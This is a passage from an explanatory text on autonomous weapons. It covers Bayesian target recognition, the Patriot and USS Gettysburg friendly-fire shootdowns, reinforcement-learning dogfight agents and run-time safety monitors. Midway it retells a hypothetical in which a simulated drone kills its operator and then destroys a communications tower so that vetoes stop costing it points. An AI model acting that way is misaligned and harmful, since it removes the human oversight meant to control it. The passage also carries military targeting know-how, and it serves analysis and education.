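Software can combine the evidence by fixed rules. If an object is descending towards the radar within a certain range of speeds and does not answer the IFF signal, the screen shows a missile symbol. Such rules are quick, and engineers can check them line by line. But they give a borderline case the same label as a clear one, and Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle" because they were unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations.

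The alternative is to work with probabilities. Bayes' rule starts from how common threats are and adjusts the odds with each piece of evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(\text{threat} \mid E)}{P(\text{no threat} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{threat})}{P(\text{no threat})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{threat})}{P(E \mid \text{no threat})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds that the object is a threat before considering the evidence. The second is the **likelihood ratio**, which measures how much more often the evidence occurs with threats than with non-threats. A fixed rule leaves out the first fraction unless its author built an assumption about it into the criteria.

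### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1,000 vehicles are moving through an area and 20 of them are rocket launchers, a base rate of 2%. A recogniser catches 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 3% of the other vehicles. It flags 19 launchers and about 29 vehicles that are not launchers, so the chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 20}{0.95 \times 20 + 0.03 \times 980} = \frac{19}{48.4} \approx 39\%$$

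This recogniser classifies about 97% of all the vehicles correctly, but most of the vehicles it flags are not launchers. There are 49 other vehicles for every launcher, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the launchers do. If 200 of the 1,000 vehicles were launchers, about 89% of the same recogniser's flags would be correct. If only two were, about 6% would be. A trial in which every fifth vehicle is a launcher would therefore greatly overstate how reliable the system's flags are when launchers are rarer.

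A second look can help a great deal. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.03, or about 32, so the first flag raises the odds from 1:49 to about 0.65:1. A second flag, with the same error rates, raises them to about 20:1, a probability of 95%. This calculation assumes that the errors in the two looks are independent, and the table shows how much that matters for vehicles that the system flags every time it looks.

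| Looks | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 19 | 29 | 39% |
| Two, with independent errors | 18 | 1 | 95% |
| Two, the second repeating half of the false alarms | 18 | 15 | 55% |
| Two, the second repeating every error | 19 | 29 | 39% |

A bus that looks like a launcher from above will probably still look like one in the next frame from the same camera, so a second view scored by the same model may add almost no evidence. A radar return, a ground patrol's report or a record of where the vehicle came from is less likely to be wrong for the same reason. However, if each look misses one launcher in 20, requiring two independent looks to both flag a vehicle would miss about two in 20.

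### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against ballistic missiles. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. Its crews could, however, fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

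Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men on board. The Cove gives the time between the classification and the loss of the aircraft as three minutes, which includes the missile's flight.

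The British inquiry found that the criteria were "very broad" because their authors had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. It thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. It also found that:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that the jet answered a single interrogation during the mission.
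- All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, and the battery did not have the codes for it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, so they had little idea of what else was in the sky.
- The planners who wrote the return procedures had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account.

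The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had learned in training to fire early and trust the system. US Central Command found no negligence and held that they had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Eleven days later, on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from near Karbala. A Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching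 reports made all three crews "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

This second look was of the kind described in the last row of the table. The two radars were of the same type and presumably ran the same classification software, so they were likely to make the same mistakes, but the crews treated their agreement as confirmation.

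Hawley gives a different account of the launch. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put their launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing, but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare, and the first available launcher fired by itself. In Hawley's account, the standby safeguard failed to prevent a second accident. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on whether anyone ordered the shot, though in both the crews were reacting to a missile that did not exist. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted, whereas Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which he considered undeserved.

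*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown before both accidents that Patriot's software misclassified some tracks. The Army did not fully fix the problem in later software and did not teach crews about it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, wrote that the encrypted mode of IFF had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had ever mustered the resolve to repair it. It also counted a third incident, in which an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

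By the Board's figures, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. Suppose that one friendly aircraft in 100 had a dead transponder and that no missile ever replied. There would then be 410 silent friendly flights along with the nine missiles, so a silent track would be a missile about 2% of the time. Speed and angle of descent would be needed to tell the missiles from the aircraft, and the criteria used to identify anti-radiation missiles this way were too loose.

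An error rate can be misleadingly low when it is measured per sortie rather than per engagement. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft about once in every 20,000 sorties, but American Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the whole campaign, and two of them (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

An engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly flies there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a high risk of error. Patriot covers lower altitudes, where its own side's aircraft regularly fly, so a much larger share of the objects it detects are friendly.

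### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

People can mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat even without an automatic mode. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F Super Hornet that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Hours earlier, the carrier group had struck the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement, and the Houthis had replied with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. The Gettysburg's crew mistook the returning jet for one of those missiles.

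The two airmen saw the interceptor turn towards them and ejected in time. A second interceptor passed one or two plane lengths behind another Super Hornet, whose crew were ready to eject. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

When USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18, the ship had lost most of its ways of recognising friendly aircraft, according to the Navy's investigation, published in December 2025. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that its IFF had failed intermittently for some time, and that it kept losing Link 16, the data link over which American ships and aircraft share their positions. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble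 too. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and their system tagged the F/A-18 and a second jet as "unknown". A new watch had just taken over without knowing about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025).

That last detail greatly affects the probabilities. If one friendly jet in 100 fails to answer and no missile answers, silence multiplies the odds of a missile by 100, but if half of the jets fail to answer, it only doubles them. The new watch would have seen the same blank on the screen in either case, and had no reason to think it was such weak evidence of a missile. It was also fairly reasonable for them to expect a missile, unlike in Iraq, because the Houthis had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times since October 2023.

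The investigation still held the captain responsible. It found the decision to shoot wrong given "the totality of information available", which included several other signs that the jets were friendly. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises a lack of joint training and the crew's failure to challenge one another. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

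Better discipline might well have prevented the shootdown, but the equipment was also a significant cause. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million on faults in Aegis, the combat system these ships use. The error continued after the first shot. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer on watch for the carrier group did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

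### When the object is a person

These aircraft at least belonged to one side for the whole flight and carried transponders meant to identify them, whereas civilians have no equivalent signal. Many fighters wear no uniform, some civilians carry rifles, and the law protects people for reasons that may not be visible in an image.

The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who means to sell them for personal gain is not taking a direct part in hostilities and keeps legal protection, but one who takes them to help the enemy loses that protection for as long as the participation lasts. In both cases a camera, whatever its resolution, would record a person carrying a crate. To tell the two apart, an observer has to know the person's intent and how the act connects to the fighting.

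Surrender is meant to be seen, but soldiers have no single agreed way to show it. Belgium and France interpret a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder a rifle. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) calls recognising surrender "a Hard Problem for Robots" and lists perception as only the first difficulty.

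Wounded soldiers are protected once they are defenceless, but they do not all lie still. Some gesture incoherently from pain, and others crawl towards the enemy's lines for help. A recogniser trained on movement could misclassify that crawl as an advance. Systems trained on images of surrender and injury would probably recognise the standard cases, such as raised hands in good light. Showing that they recognise the rest would be much harder, because the range of gestures is open-ended and their meaning depends on what happened just before.

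When there is doubt, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian, and to make a similar presumption about objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses. Attackers must judge whether they have enough indications, in the circumstances, to justify an attack. The Patriot criteria, by contrast, counted the lack of a friendly reply towards a hostile classification. Under the Protocol, attackers need positive evidence that a person is a lawful target, and a lack of evidence that the person is a civilian does not contribute to it.

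The rule sets no numerical threshold for doubt. A flag that is right 39% of the time surely leaves doubt. At 95%, one flagged person in 20 is still not a target, and lawyers cannot settle by arithmetic whether that is good enough. The rule applies to the person in view, but even a well-calibrated score describes only a group of similar cases. In practice, a system needs a way to mark a case as doubtful and hold fire, which a recogniser lacks if it must label every figure "fighter" or "civilian".

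Beyond the limits of today's recognisers, the ICRC argues that commanders have to judge strikes before launch, while a person's status can change within seconds. It therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that a swarm unable to recognise the wounded could keep striking them until nobody was left alive, which may violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. It wants states to prohibit such weapons altogether.

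### Settings without civilians

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that a system need not recognise civilians where there are none, and the Red Cross acknowledges that most such weapons already operate in such places. In the terms of Bayes' rule, a low base rate of civilians makes it unlikely that a system will mistake one for a target, even if its recogniser cannot reliably tell them apart. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) directly addresses the objection about civilians and surrender. It concedes that the weapons have "very real limitations" but regards them as a step towards less brutal wars.

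The reply is strong for some targets, because a weapon triggered by the sonar signature of a particular military submarine is unlikely to go off at a merchant ship. The reply is much weaker for objects that are military only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service before the strike. Civilians may also enter the area after launch, for example if refugees take a road that was empty when the commander checked it.

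An area without civilians can still contain soldiers who have stopped fighting. Sparrow argues that a weapon's inability to recognise surrender need not rule it out if its targets have only a short time to surrender between launch and impact. Ordinary shells have the same limitation. The problem is much more serious for a weapon that searches for hours, because a tank crew may have abandoned their vehicle and put up their hands long before the weapon finds them.

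## Combat agents trained by trial and error

Once someone has judged an aircraft hostile, a fighter still has to reach a position from which it can shoot and its opponent cannot. The best manoeuvre at any moment depends on what the opponent does next, so engineers use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train software agents to fly the fighter. The best-documented example is the AlphaDogfight Trials, a DARPA contest in 2019 and 2020 in which software agents flew simulated F-16s in gun fights against each other and finally against a human pilot.

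### How an agent learns to dogfight

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the agent that Lockheed Martin entered. Its learning problem had four parts:

- The **state** lists the position, speed, attitude and remaining health of both aircraft.
- The **action** sets the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder, 50 times per simulated second.
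- The **policy**, written $\pi$, is the neural network that turns a state into an action.
- The **reward** is a number that the simulator returns. In the trials it came from damage to the opponent.

The simulation calculated damage from the aircraft's positions instead of modelling bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of the attacker's nose. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was $(3000-d)/2500$, so it rose from zero at 3,000 feet to its maximum at 500.

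Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the many ways a fight can go. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At 50 steps a second, a $\gamma$ of 0.99 would give a hit ten seconds from now less than 1% of the weight of a hit now, and the agent would neglect slow manoeuvres whose rewards come later. A $\gamma$ of 0.999 would give the same hit about 61%.

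The policy started out flying almost at random. Lockheed's software stored what happened in each fight and trained a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward would follow from an action in a given state. It then adjusted the policy to choose actions more often when the critic predicted high reward for them. A small bonus for varied actions kept the policy from settling on the first manoeuvre that worked.

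An agent that flies at random will hardly ever get an opponent into a two-degree cone, so at first it has almost no reward to learn from. Lockheed's engineers solved this with **reward shaping**, which means adding smaller, more frequent rewards for behaviour that experts consider useful. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator, was warier. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, warn that shaping tends to reward behaviour its designers did not intend. For APL's own agent they began with easier fights and made them gradually harder, and they used **self-play**:

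1. The newest agent fights older, frozen copies of itself, and meets the more skilled copies more often.
2. Once it wins a large enough share of these fights, the software adds a frozen copy of it to the pool.
3. Training continues against the larger pool.

Learning by trial and error takes an enormous number of fights, so agents train in simulators that run much faster than real time. *AI Versus Ace* reports that Heron Systems, the small company that won the contest, trained its agent on four billion simulated dogfights. The agent did not keep learning during the contest.

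### Five fights to none

Eight teams took part, from a university institute to Lockheed Martin. Their agents first fought APL's, the simplest of which just flew straight and level. In the finals in August 2020, Heron beat Aurora by 17 kills to 2 and Lockheed by 16 to 4. Heron's agent then fought a human F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who had graduated from the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course and flew with a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five fights without being hit. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the same course five times out of five.

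Heron's agent won largely by pointing its nose at the oncoming opponent and damaging it as the two aircraft closed. Heron engineer Ben Bell told Sandboxx News (*AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*) that Lockheed's agent often did the same, and that Heron gained the advantage whenever the Lockheed aircraft's nose drifted a degree off target.

Training rules forbid human pilots to fire guns head-on. The U.S. Navy's *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01*, which covers air combat in its training jet, states that "head-on guns are prohibited" and sets a minimum range of 1,000 feet for tracking with guns. Pilots watching the trials pointed out that Heron's approach would break their rules too. According to DeMay and colleagues, Banger fought with tactics close to standard F-16 tactics and lasted longer only in the fifth fight, when he manoeuvred aggressively to avoid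 the early head-on passes.

The score therefore compares a pilot whose habits come from those rules with an agent that never had to follow them. The agent also received exact data on both aircraft, with no sensor noise. Aviation Today (2020) reported that an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event called the agent's aim "superhuman" but cautioned that nobody has such information in a real fight. Banger also had an advantage, because he could turn at nine times the force of gravity without feeling it.

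### What the reward leaves out

Pope and colleagues list two ways for an aircraft to lose its health in the trials, taking damage and dropping below 1,000 feet, and do not include colliding with the opponent. The damage formula gave its highest value at a distance of 500 feet. Two jets closing at 1,600 feet per second go from 3,000 feet apart to 500 in about 1.6 seconds, and then have a third of a second to avoid each other.

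Researchers call this **reward misspecification**, a difference between the reward and what the designers want. It can occur without a programming error. Pilots don't have to follow training rules in wartime, and a head-on shot may sometimes be the best one available. But training favours whatever behaviour earns a high reward, so if the reward omits a risk, the agent doesn't learn to avoid it.

The weight on the agent's own survival matters as much as the omissions. Suppose a head-on pass ends in a kill with probability $p$ and otherwise in the agent's own loss. If a kill earns 1 and a loss costs $c$, the pass has a positive expected reward when

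$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Bell said that Heron's agent placed equal emphasis on damaging the opponent and limiting its own risk, and that it would take a 51% chance of a kill, which is what the formula gives for $c = 1$. An air force that fought at those odds would lose 49 jets for every 51 it shot down. With $c = 3$, the agent would need a 75% chance. Bell said, correctly, that Heron could make its agent more cautious, but someone has to choose $c$, which means deciding how many of one's own aircraft an enemy aircraft is worth.

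Later work has also had difficulty designing a complete reward. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes agents that trained with a shared team reward and developed cooperative tactics that fighter pilots recognised from their own training. The reward was evidently still incomplete despite these familiar tactics, since the paper's list of future work includes adding a term for how likely a shot is to kill.

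The most famous example of reward misspecification in a weapon is hypothetical. At a conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites, with a human operator who could veto its strikes. He said the drone killed the operator because the vetoes kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower instead. News outlets around the world reported this as a real test. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken, that it was a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

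The story's logic is sound, because if a veto loses the agent points, training favours ways of getting round it. But an agent could learn this only in a simulator where it could attack the operator and the tower, and where destroying them stopped the vetoes. AlphaDogfight's simulator had two aircraft and a minimum altitude, but no operator or tower.

### The X-62A flights

DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that in December 2022 developers loaded their agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments, and flew it several times over a few days. In September 2023 the agents flew it for two weeks against an F-16 with a human pilot. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

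Two pilots aboard the X-62A monitored its systems, switched between agents and could disengage the AI. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that they never had to disengage it during the dogfights. Officials would not tell Defense News (2024) how often the X-62A won. The trials are therefore good evidence that a learned agent can fly hard near another aircraft without its safety pilots stepping in, but they provide no public evidence that it fights better than a person. DARPA's programme manager said the purpose had been safe testing. Unlike the agents of 2020, these had to obey airframe limits and combat training rules.

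Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Aerospace America reported that engineers often made the changes overnight and uploaded them while the jet was taxiing or already in the air. Correcting an agent this quickly is useful, but it also means that the early flights tested software that the team later changed. The 21 flights without an intervention are therefore weaker evidence than 21 flights of one finished version would be.

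For years the agents on the X-62A also relied heavily on simulated sensor data, but in April 2026 an agent used a live infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). It made 27 intercepts over eight flights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls them successful but does not give the number of attempts. An intercept means flying into a tactical position, not winning a fight. Lockheed had announced flights in February in which an agent on the same aircraft practised evading missiles.

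By July 2026 an agent was also flying a standard F-16 whose pilot could take back control with a switch. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran the programme for DARPA and had commanded the Test Pilot School, said "many hard questions remain" about how trustworthy combat AI would be in the confusion of modern war (DARPA (2026)).

### Who fires the missile

In modern air combat, pilots mostly fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see. Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, flew a Swedish Gripen E in this kind of fight three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the last time against a real Gripen D. According to the aircraft's maker, Saab, Centaur carried out the manoeuvres and cued the pilot to fire. The pilot, who was on board, decided whether to do so.

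Uncrewed fighters have no pilot on board to make that decision. The US Air Force plans to buy at least 500 "collaborative combat aircraft", uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters, by 2032. In the programme's first missile shot, Anduril's YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120 at a target that existed only as data (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). In November 2026, General Atomics' YFQ-42A launched a live AIM-120, also at a digital target (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*).

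A test against a digital target can show that the aircraft receives target data and releases the missile properly, but not that it would find an enemy or tell enemy from friend. Turkey's uncrewed Kizilelma had already gone further by shooting down a flying target.

The American aircraft apparently fire on a person's order. In a statement on the November shot, quoted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026), the Air Force said earlier flights had checked that "operator commands were executed precisely by the platform". This describes the preparations, not the launch, and leaves open how much the operator would know about the target. Stassis calls the aircraft "semiautonomous", which in the Pentagon's vocabulary would mean that an operator selects the weapon's targets.

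### Why skill in the simulator may not carry over

Two recent experiments with small drones help to show where simulation differs from real flight. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a pursuit policy that was trained in a simulator and then flew a real quadcopter without further training. The quadcopter chased a simulated evader round an indoor arena of 8 by 8 by 5 metres. Cameras on the walls measured the quadcopter's position 200 times a second, so the policy's information was nearly as perfect as it had been in training.

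*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) tested the harder version of the task outdoors. The interceptor struggled to keep a moving aircraft in its camera's view, and when it missed, the researchers could not tell whether the policy or the perception software was to blame. They then replaced the real target with a virtual one, whose position the interceptor was always given, and the policy intercepted it. In these two cases, at least, the flying skills transferred reasonably well and perception was the weak point, which is consistent with how recognisers have performed in new landscapes.

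The outdoor flights also revealed smaller mismatches between training and flight. Earlier flights had supplied data 10 to 20 times a second to a policy trained on data arriving 40 to 50 times a second. In the simulator, each engagement ended when the interceptor reached its target, so the policy was never trained on what to do next. In the air, the interceptor flew straight through the virtual target and, in three of six flights, turned violently to find it again.

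Changing the aircraft can also affect how well a policy performs. In *BVR Sim*, Sun and Tan (2026) trained a policy only on a simulated F-16, then had it fly four other types. They adapted the flight controller to each type but did not retrain the policy, which won 45.5% of its fights on average. That is a fair result without retraining, but few commanders would use the policy in combat at that win rate.

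Real opponents can differ from those in training far more than real aircraft do, and they have a reason to. Self-play protects an agent against its own past tactics and similar ones, but gives no assurance about tactics that none of its copies tried. For example, in 2023 researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a self-taught system that plays the board game Go better than any human. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo with a strategy that would lose to an ordinary amateur. KataGo had played millions of games against itself without learning to counter that strategy. An air force that captured an enemy's agent, or built a good imitation, could use a simulator to search for a strategy that beats it.

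Engineers cannot find such weaknesses by reading the agent's code, just as they cannot read a recogniser's rule for "tank". Each network in Lockheed's agent has a hidden layer of 12,288 artificial neurons. The agent has several specialised low-level policies and another network that selects among them, so an engineer can at least see which policy was controlling the aircraft at a given moment. It is still hard to establish why the network selected that policy, or what it would do in a state that no test included. This is one reason aviation authorities have historically kept machine learning out of flight-critical systems, and it means acceptance testers have a very large range of situations to sample.

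### A simpler controller that can take over

**Run-time assurance** enforces safety limits without requiring engineers to understand the network. A monitor checks the aircraft's state many times a second. If the learned agent is about to break a limit, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. This works as long as the monitor and the backup are correct.

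Suppose the limit is a minimum altitude, and the backup levels the wings and pulls up. A jet at speed $v$ is diving at an angle $\theta$. The switch takes $\tau$ seconds, and the pull-up then bends the flight path along an arc with acceleration $a$. The monitor can leave the agent in control as long as the height $h$ above the limit satisfies

$$h > v\tau\sin\theta + \frac{v^2}{a}(1-\cos\theta)$$

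The first term is the height lost during the switch and the second is the height lost in the pull-up. At 250 metres per second in a 45-degree dive, with a one-second delay and a pull-up at four times the acceleration of gravity, the monitor must act at a height of about 640 metres. The automatic system that keeps F-35s from flying into the ground works on a similar principle. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School also used the X-62A to test safety rules that stop an agent from exceeding limits set by its users, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

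The guarantee holds only if the assumptions behind it are true. If the jet is damaged or heavily loaded and can pull only three times gravity, it needs about 800 metres to level out, and a monitor that waits until the jet is 640 metres above the limit will let it drop some 160 metres below. A wrong altitude reading can also let the jet drop below the limit, and it may mislead both the agent and the monitor.

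Avoiding other aircraft requires a much harder calculation than avoiding the ground. To guarantee a minimum distance from an opponent, the monitor has to assume the worst manoeuvre the opponent could make, so in a close dogfight the backup might be in control most of the time. The backup's recovery is also predictable, so an enemy who knows that the jet will level its wings and climb at a certain height can wait for it there. If the agent trains with the monitor switched on, it may never experience the crashes that would have taught it to pull up by itself.

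A monitor's main limitation is that it can enforce only rules that someone can write down and a sensor can check, such as altitude limits, airspace boundaries and no-fire zones. It cannot enforce a rule against shooting at friendly aircraft, because that requires the same identification that failed over Iraq and the Red Sea, and no simpler, verified program does it better. A monitor can still block a shot whenever identification is in doubt. This is a safe default, though it may endanger an aircraft that needs to fire first. The monitor has to act before the missile is released, since handing the jet to a backup controller afterwards cannot recall it.

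## Deciding to engage, to wait or to break off

In the earlier example, a vehicle was about 95% likely to be a rocket launcher after two flags. To decide whether to attack it, someone still has to weigh the benefit of destroying a launcher against the harm of hitting a bus.

### The simplest engagement rule

Let $p$ be the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. Let $B$ be the benefit of destroying a launcher, including the harm it would otherwise have done, and $C$ the cost of striking anything else. If holding fire counts as zero, an attack is worth making when

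$$pB > (1-p)C$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $p(B+C) > C$, so the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

The bar depends only on the ratio of $C$ to $B$. If they are equal, the bar is 50%, which is why Heron's dogfighting agent would accept a 51% chance of a kill. If hitting the wrong vehicle is 19 times as bad as hitting a launcher is good, the bar is 95%.

The twice-flagged vehicle barely meets the threshold, with odds of about 20.5 to 1 where the rule requires 19 to 1. This assumes a false positive rate of 3%. If the rate in the field is 6%, each flag multiplies the odds by about 16 instead of 32. Two flags then give odds of about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%, and the attack should not go ahead. The screen would still show 95%, because the software uses the 3% rate its engineers gave it.

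Among the 1,000 vehicles in the example, doubling the error rate to 6% raises the expected number of harmless vehicles that get two flags from 0.9 to 3.5. A cautious army could require every attack to meet its probability threshold even at the worst error rate it considers plausible. If that rate is 6%, an attack would need a third independent flag, which raises the probability that the vehicle is a target to about 99%.

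### What the arithmetic leaves out

The rule penalises only mistaken identity. A missile that hits a real launcher can also kill the family in the house next door, however high $p$ was. An engineer could subtract another term for expected harm to bystanders, but this would still not be the legal test of proportionality, which weighs that harm against the military advantage of the attack.

Both the military advantage of an attack and the civilian harm it may cause depend on circumstances. The ICRC points out that the advantage of destroying identical objects changes as the wider battle develops. Destroying a launcher that covers a bridge may matter a great deal on the morning of a crossing and very little the day after. Attackers must also count indirect harm that they can reasonably foresee, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its power. An army that programmed its software with a fixed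 number of acceptable civilian deaths per launcher would have made the judgement before knowing the facts on which it depends. Software can still help by estimating how many people are in a building.

The formula also permits attacks that the law forbids. If $B$ were nine times $C$, the threshold would fall to 10%, and a weapon could attack vehicles that were civilian nine times out of ten. But the duty to verify targets and the presumption of civilian status apply however valuable the target might be, so any threshold in software needs a minimum that does not depend on $B$.

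Assigning a value to $B$ is harder still when one weapon can strike several times. Some states, including France, Germany, Britain and the United States, hold that commanders must assess the advantage for the attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this where the strikes belong together, for example when loitering munitions hunt the radars of a single air-defence system. Otherwise, it says, commanders must weigh each strike separately.

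Lawyers also disagree about when such an attack begins. The ICRC says it begins when the weapon is activated, because that is the last moment a person can make the legal assessments. On this view, a commander who launches a weapon at six o'clock must already be satisfied that every strike it might make by eight would be lawful. The threshold in its software is then a technical check within a judgement the commander has already made.

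### Looking again

So far the choice has been between attacking now and never attacking. Usually there is also the option of another look, and statisticians worked out during the Second World War how to use it. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, then analysts in a US government research group at Columbia University, came across the problem that led Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis, according to Coleman, in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a test that lets the evidence determine how many observations to make. Applied to the launchers, it works as follows:

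1. Start with a likelihood ratio of 1.
2. After each look, multiply it by the ratio for what the recogniser reported. A flag multiplies it by 0.95/0.03, or about 32. The lack of a flag multiplies it by 0.05/0.97, which is the same as dividing by about 19.
3. If the result reaches an upper limit, treat the vehicle as a launcher. If it falls to a lower limit, dismiss it. Otherwise look again.

The limits follow from the stakes. Before any look, the odds are 1 to 49, and the 95% bar requires 19 to 1, so the upper limit is $19 \times 49 = 931$. If the army is content to dismiss a vehicle once its chance of being a launcher is below 0.5%, the lower limit is about 0.25. One vehicle might go through the test like this:

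| Look | Recogniser's report | Likelihood ratio so far | Chance that it is a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 | 2% |
| First | Flag | 32 | 39% |
| Second | No flag | 1.6 | 3% |
| Third | Flag | 52 | 51% |
| Fourth | Flag | 1,637 | 97% |

The test saves effort because it drops 97% of the harmless vehicles after a single look, though it also drops one launcher in 20. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

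Wald showed that for a harmless vehicle, the chance of ever reaching an upper limit of 931 by luck is at most 1 in 931, however long the system watches.

These results hold only if the engineers know the error rates and the looks are independent. Successive video frames are not independent, so at 25 frames a second, software that counted every frame as a separate look could raise its estimate from 2% to 95% in less than a tenth of a second. A usable version has to wait until something relevant has changed, such as the viewing angle or the sensor, before counting another look.

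### When the target may fire first

Waiting is risky if the vehicle really is a launcher, because it may fire or drive away. Let $q$ be the chance that it does either before the next look, and suppose that an attack after it has done so achieves nothing.

Take the vehicle with two flags, at 95.3%, and keep $C$ at 19 times $B$. Attacking immediately has an expected value of only about $0.07B$, since the vehicle barely clears the bar. The alternative is to look a third time and attack only if the recogniser flags the vehicle again. The value of that plan is

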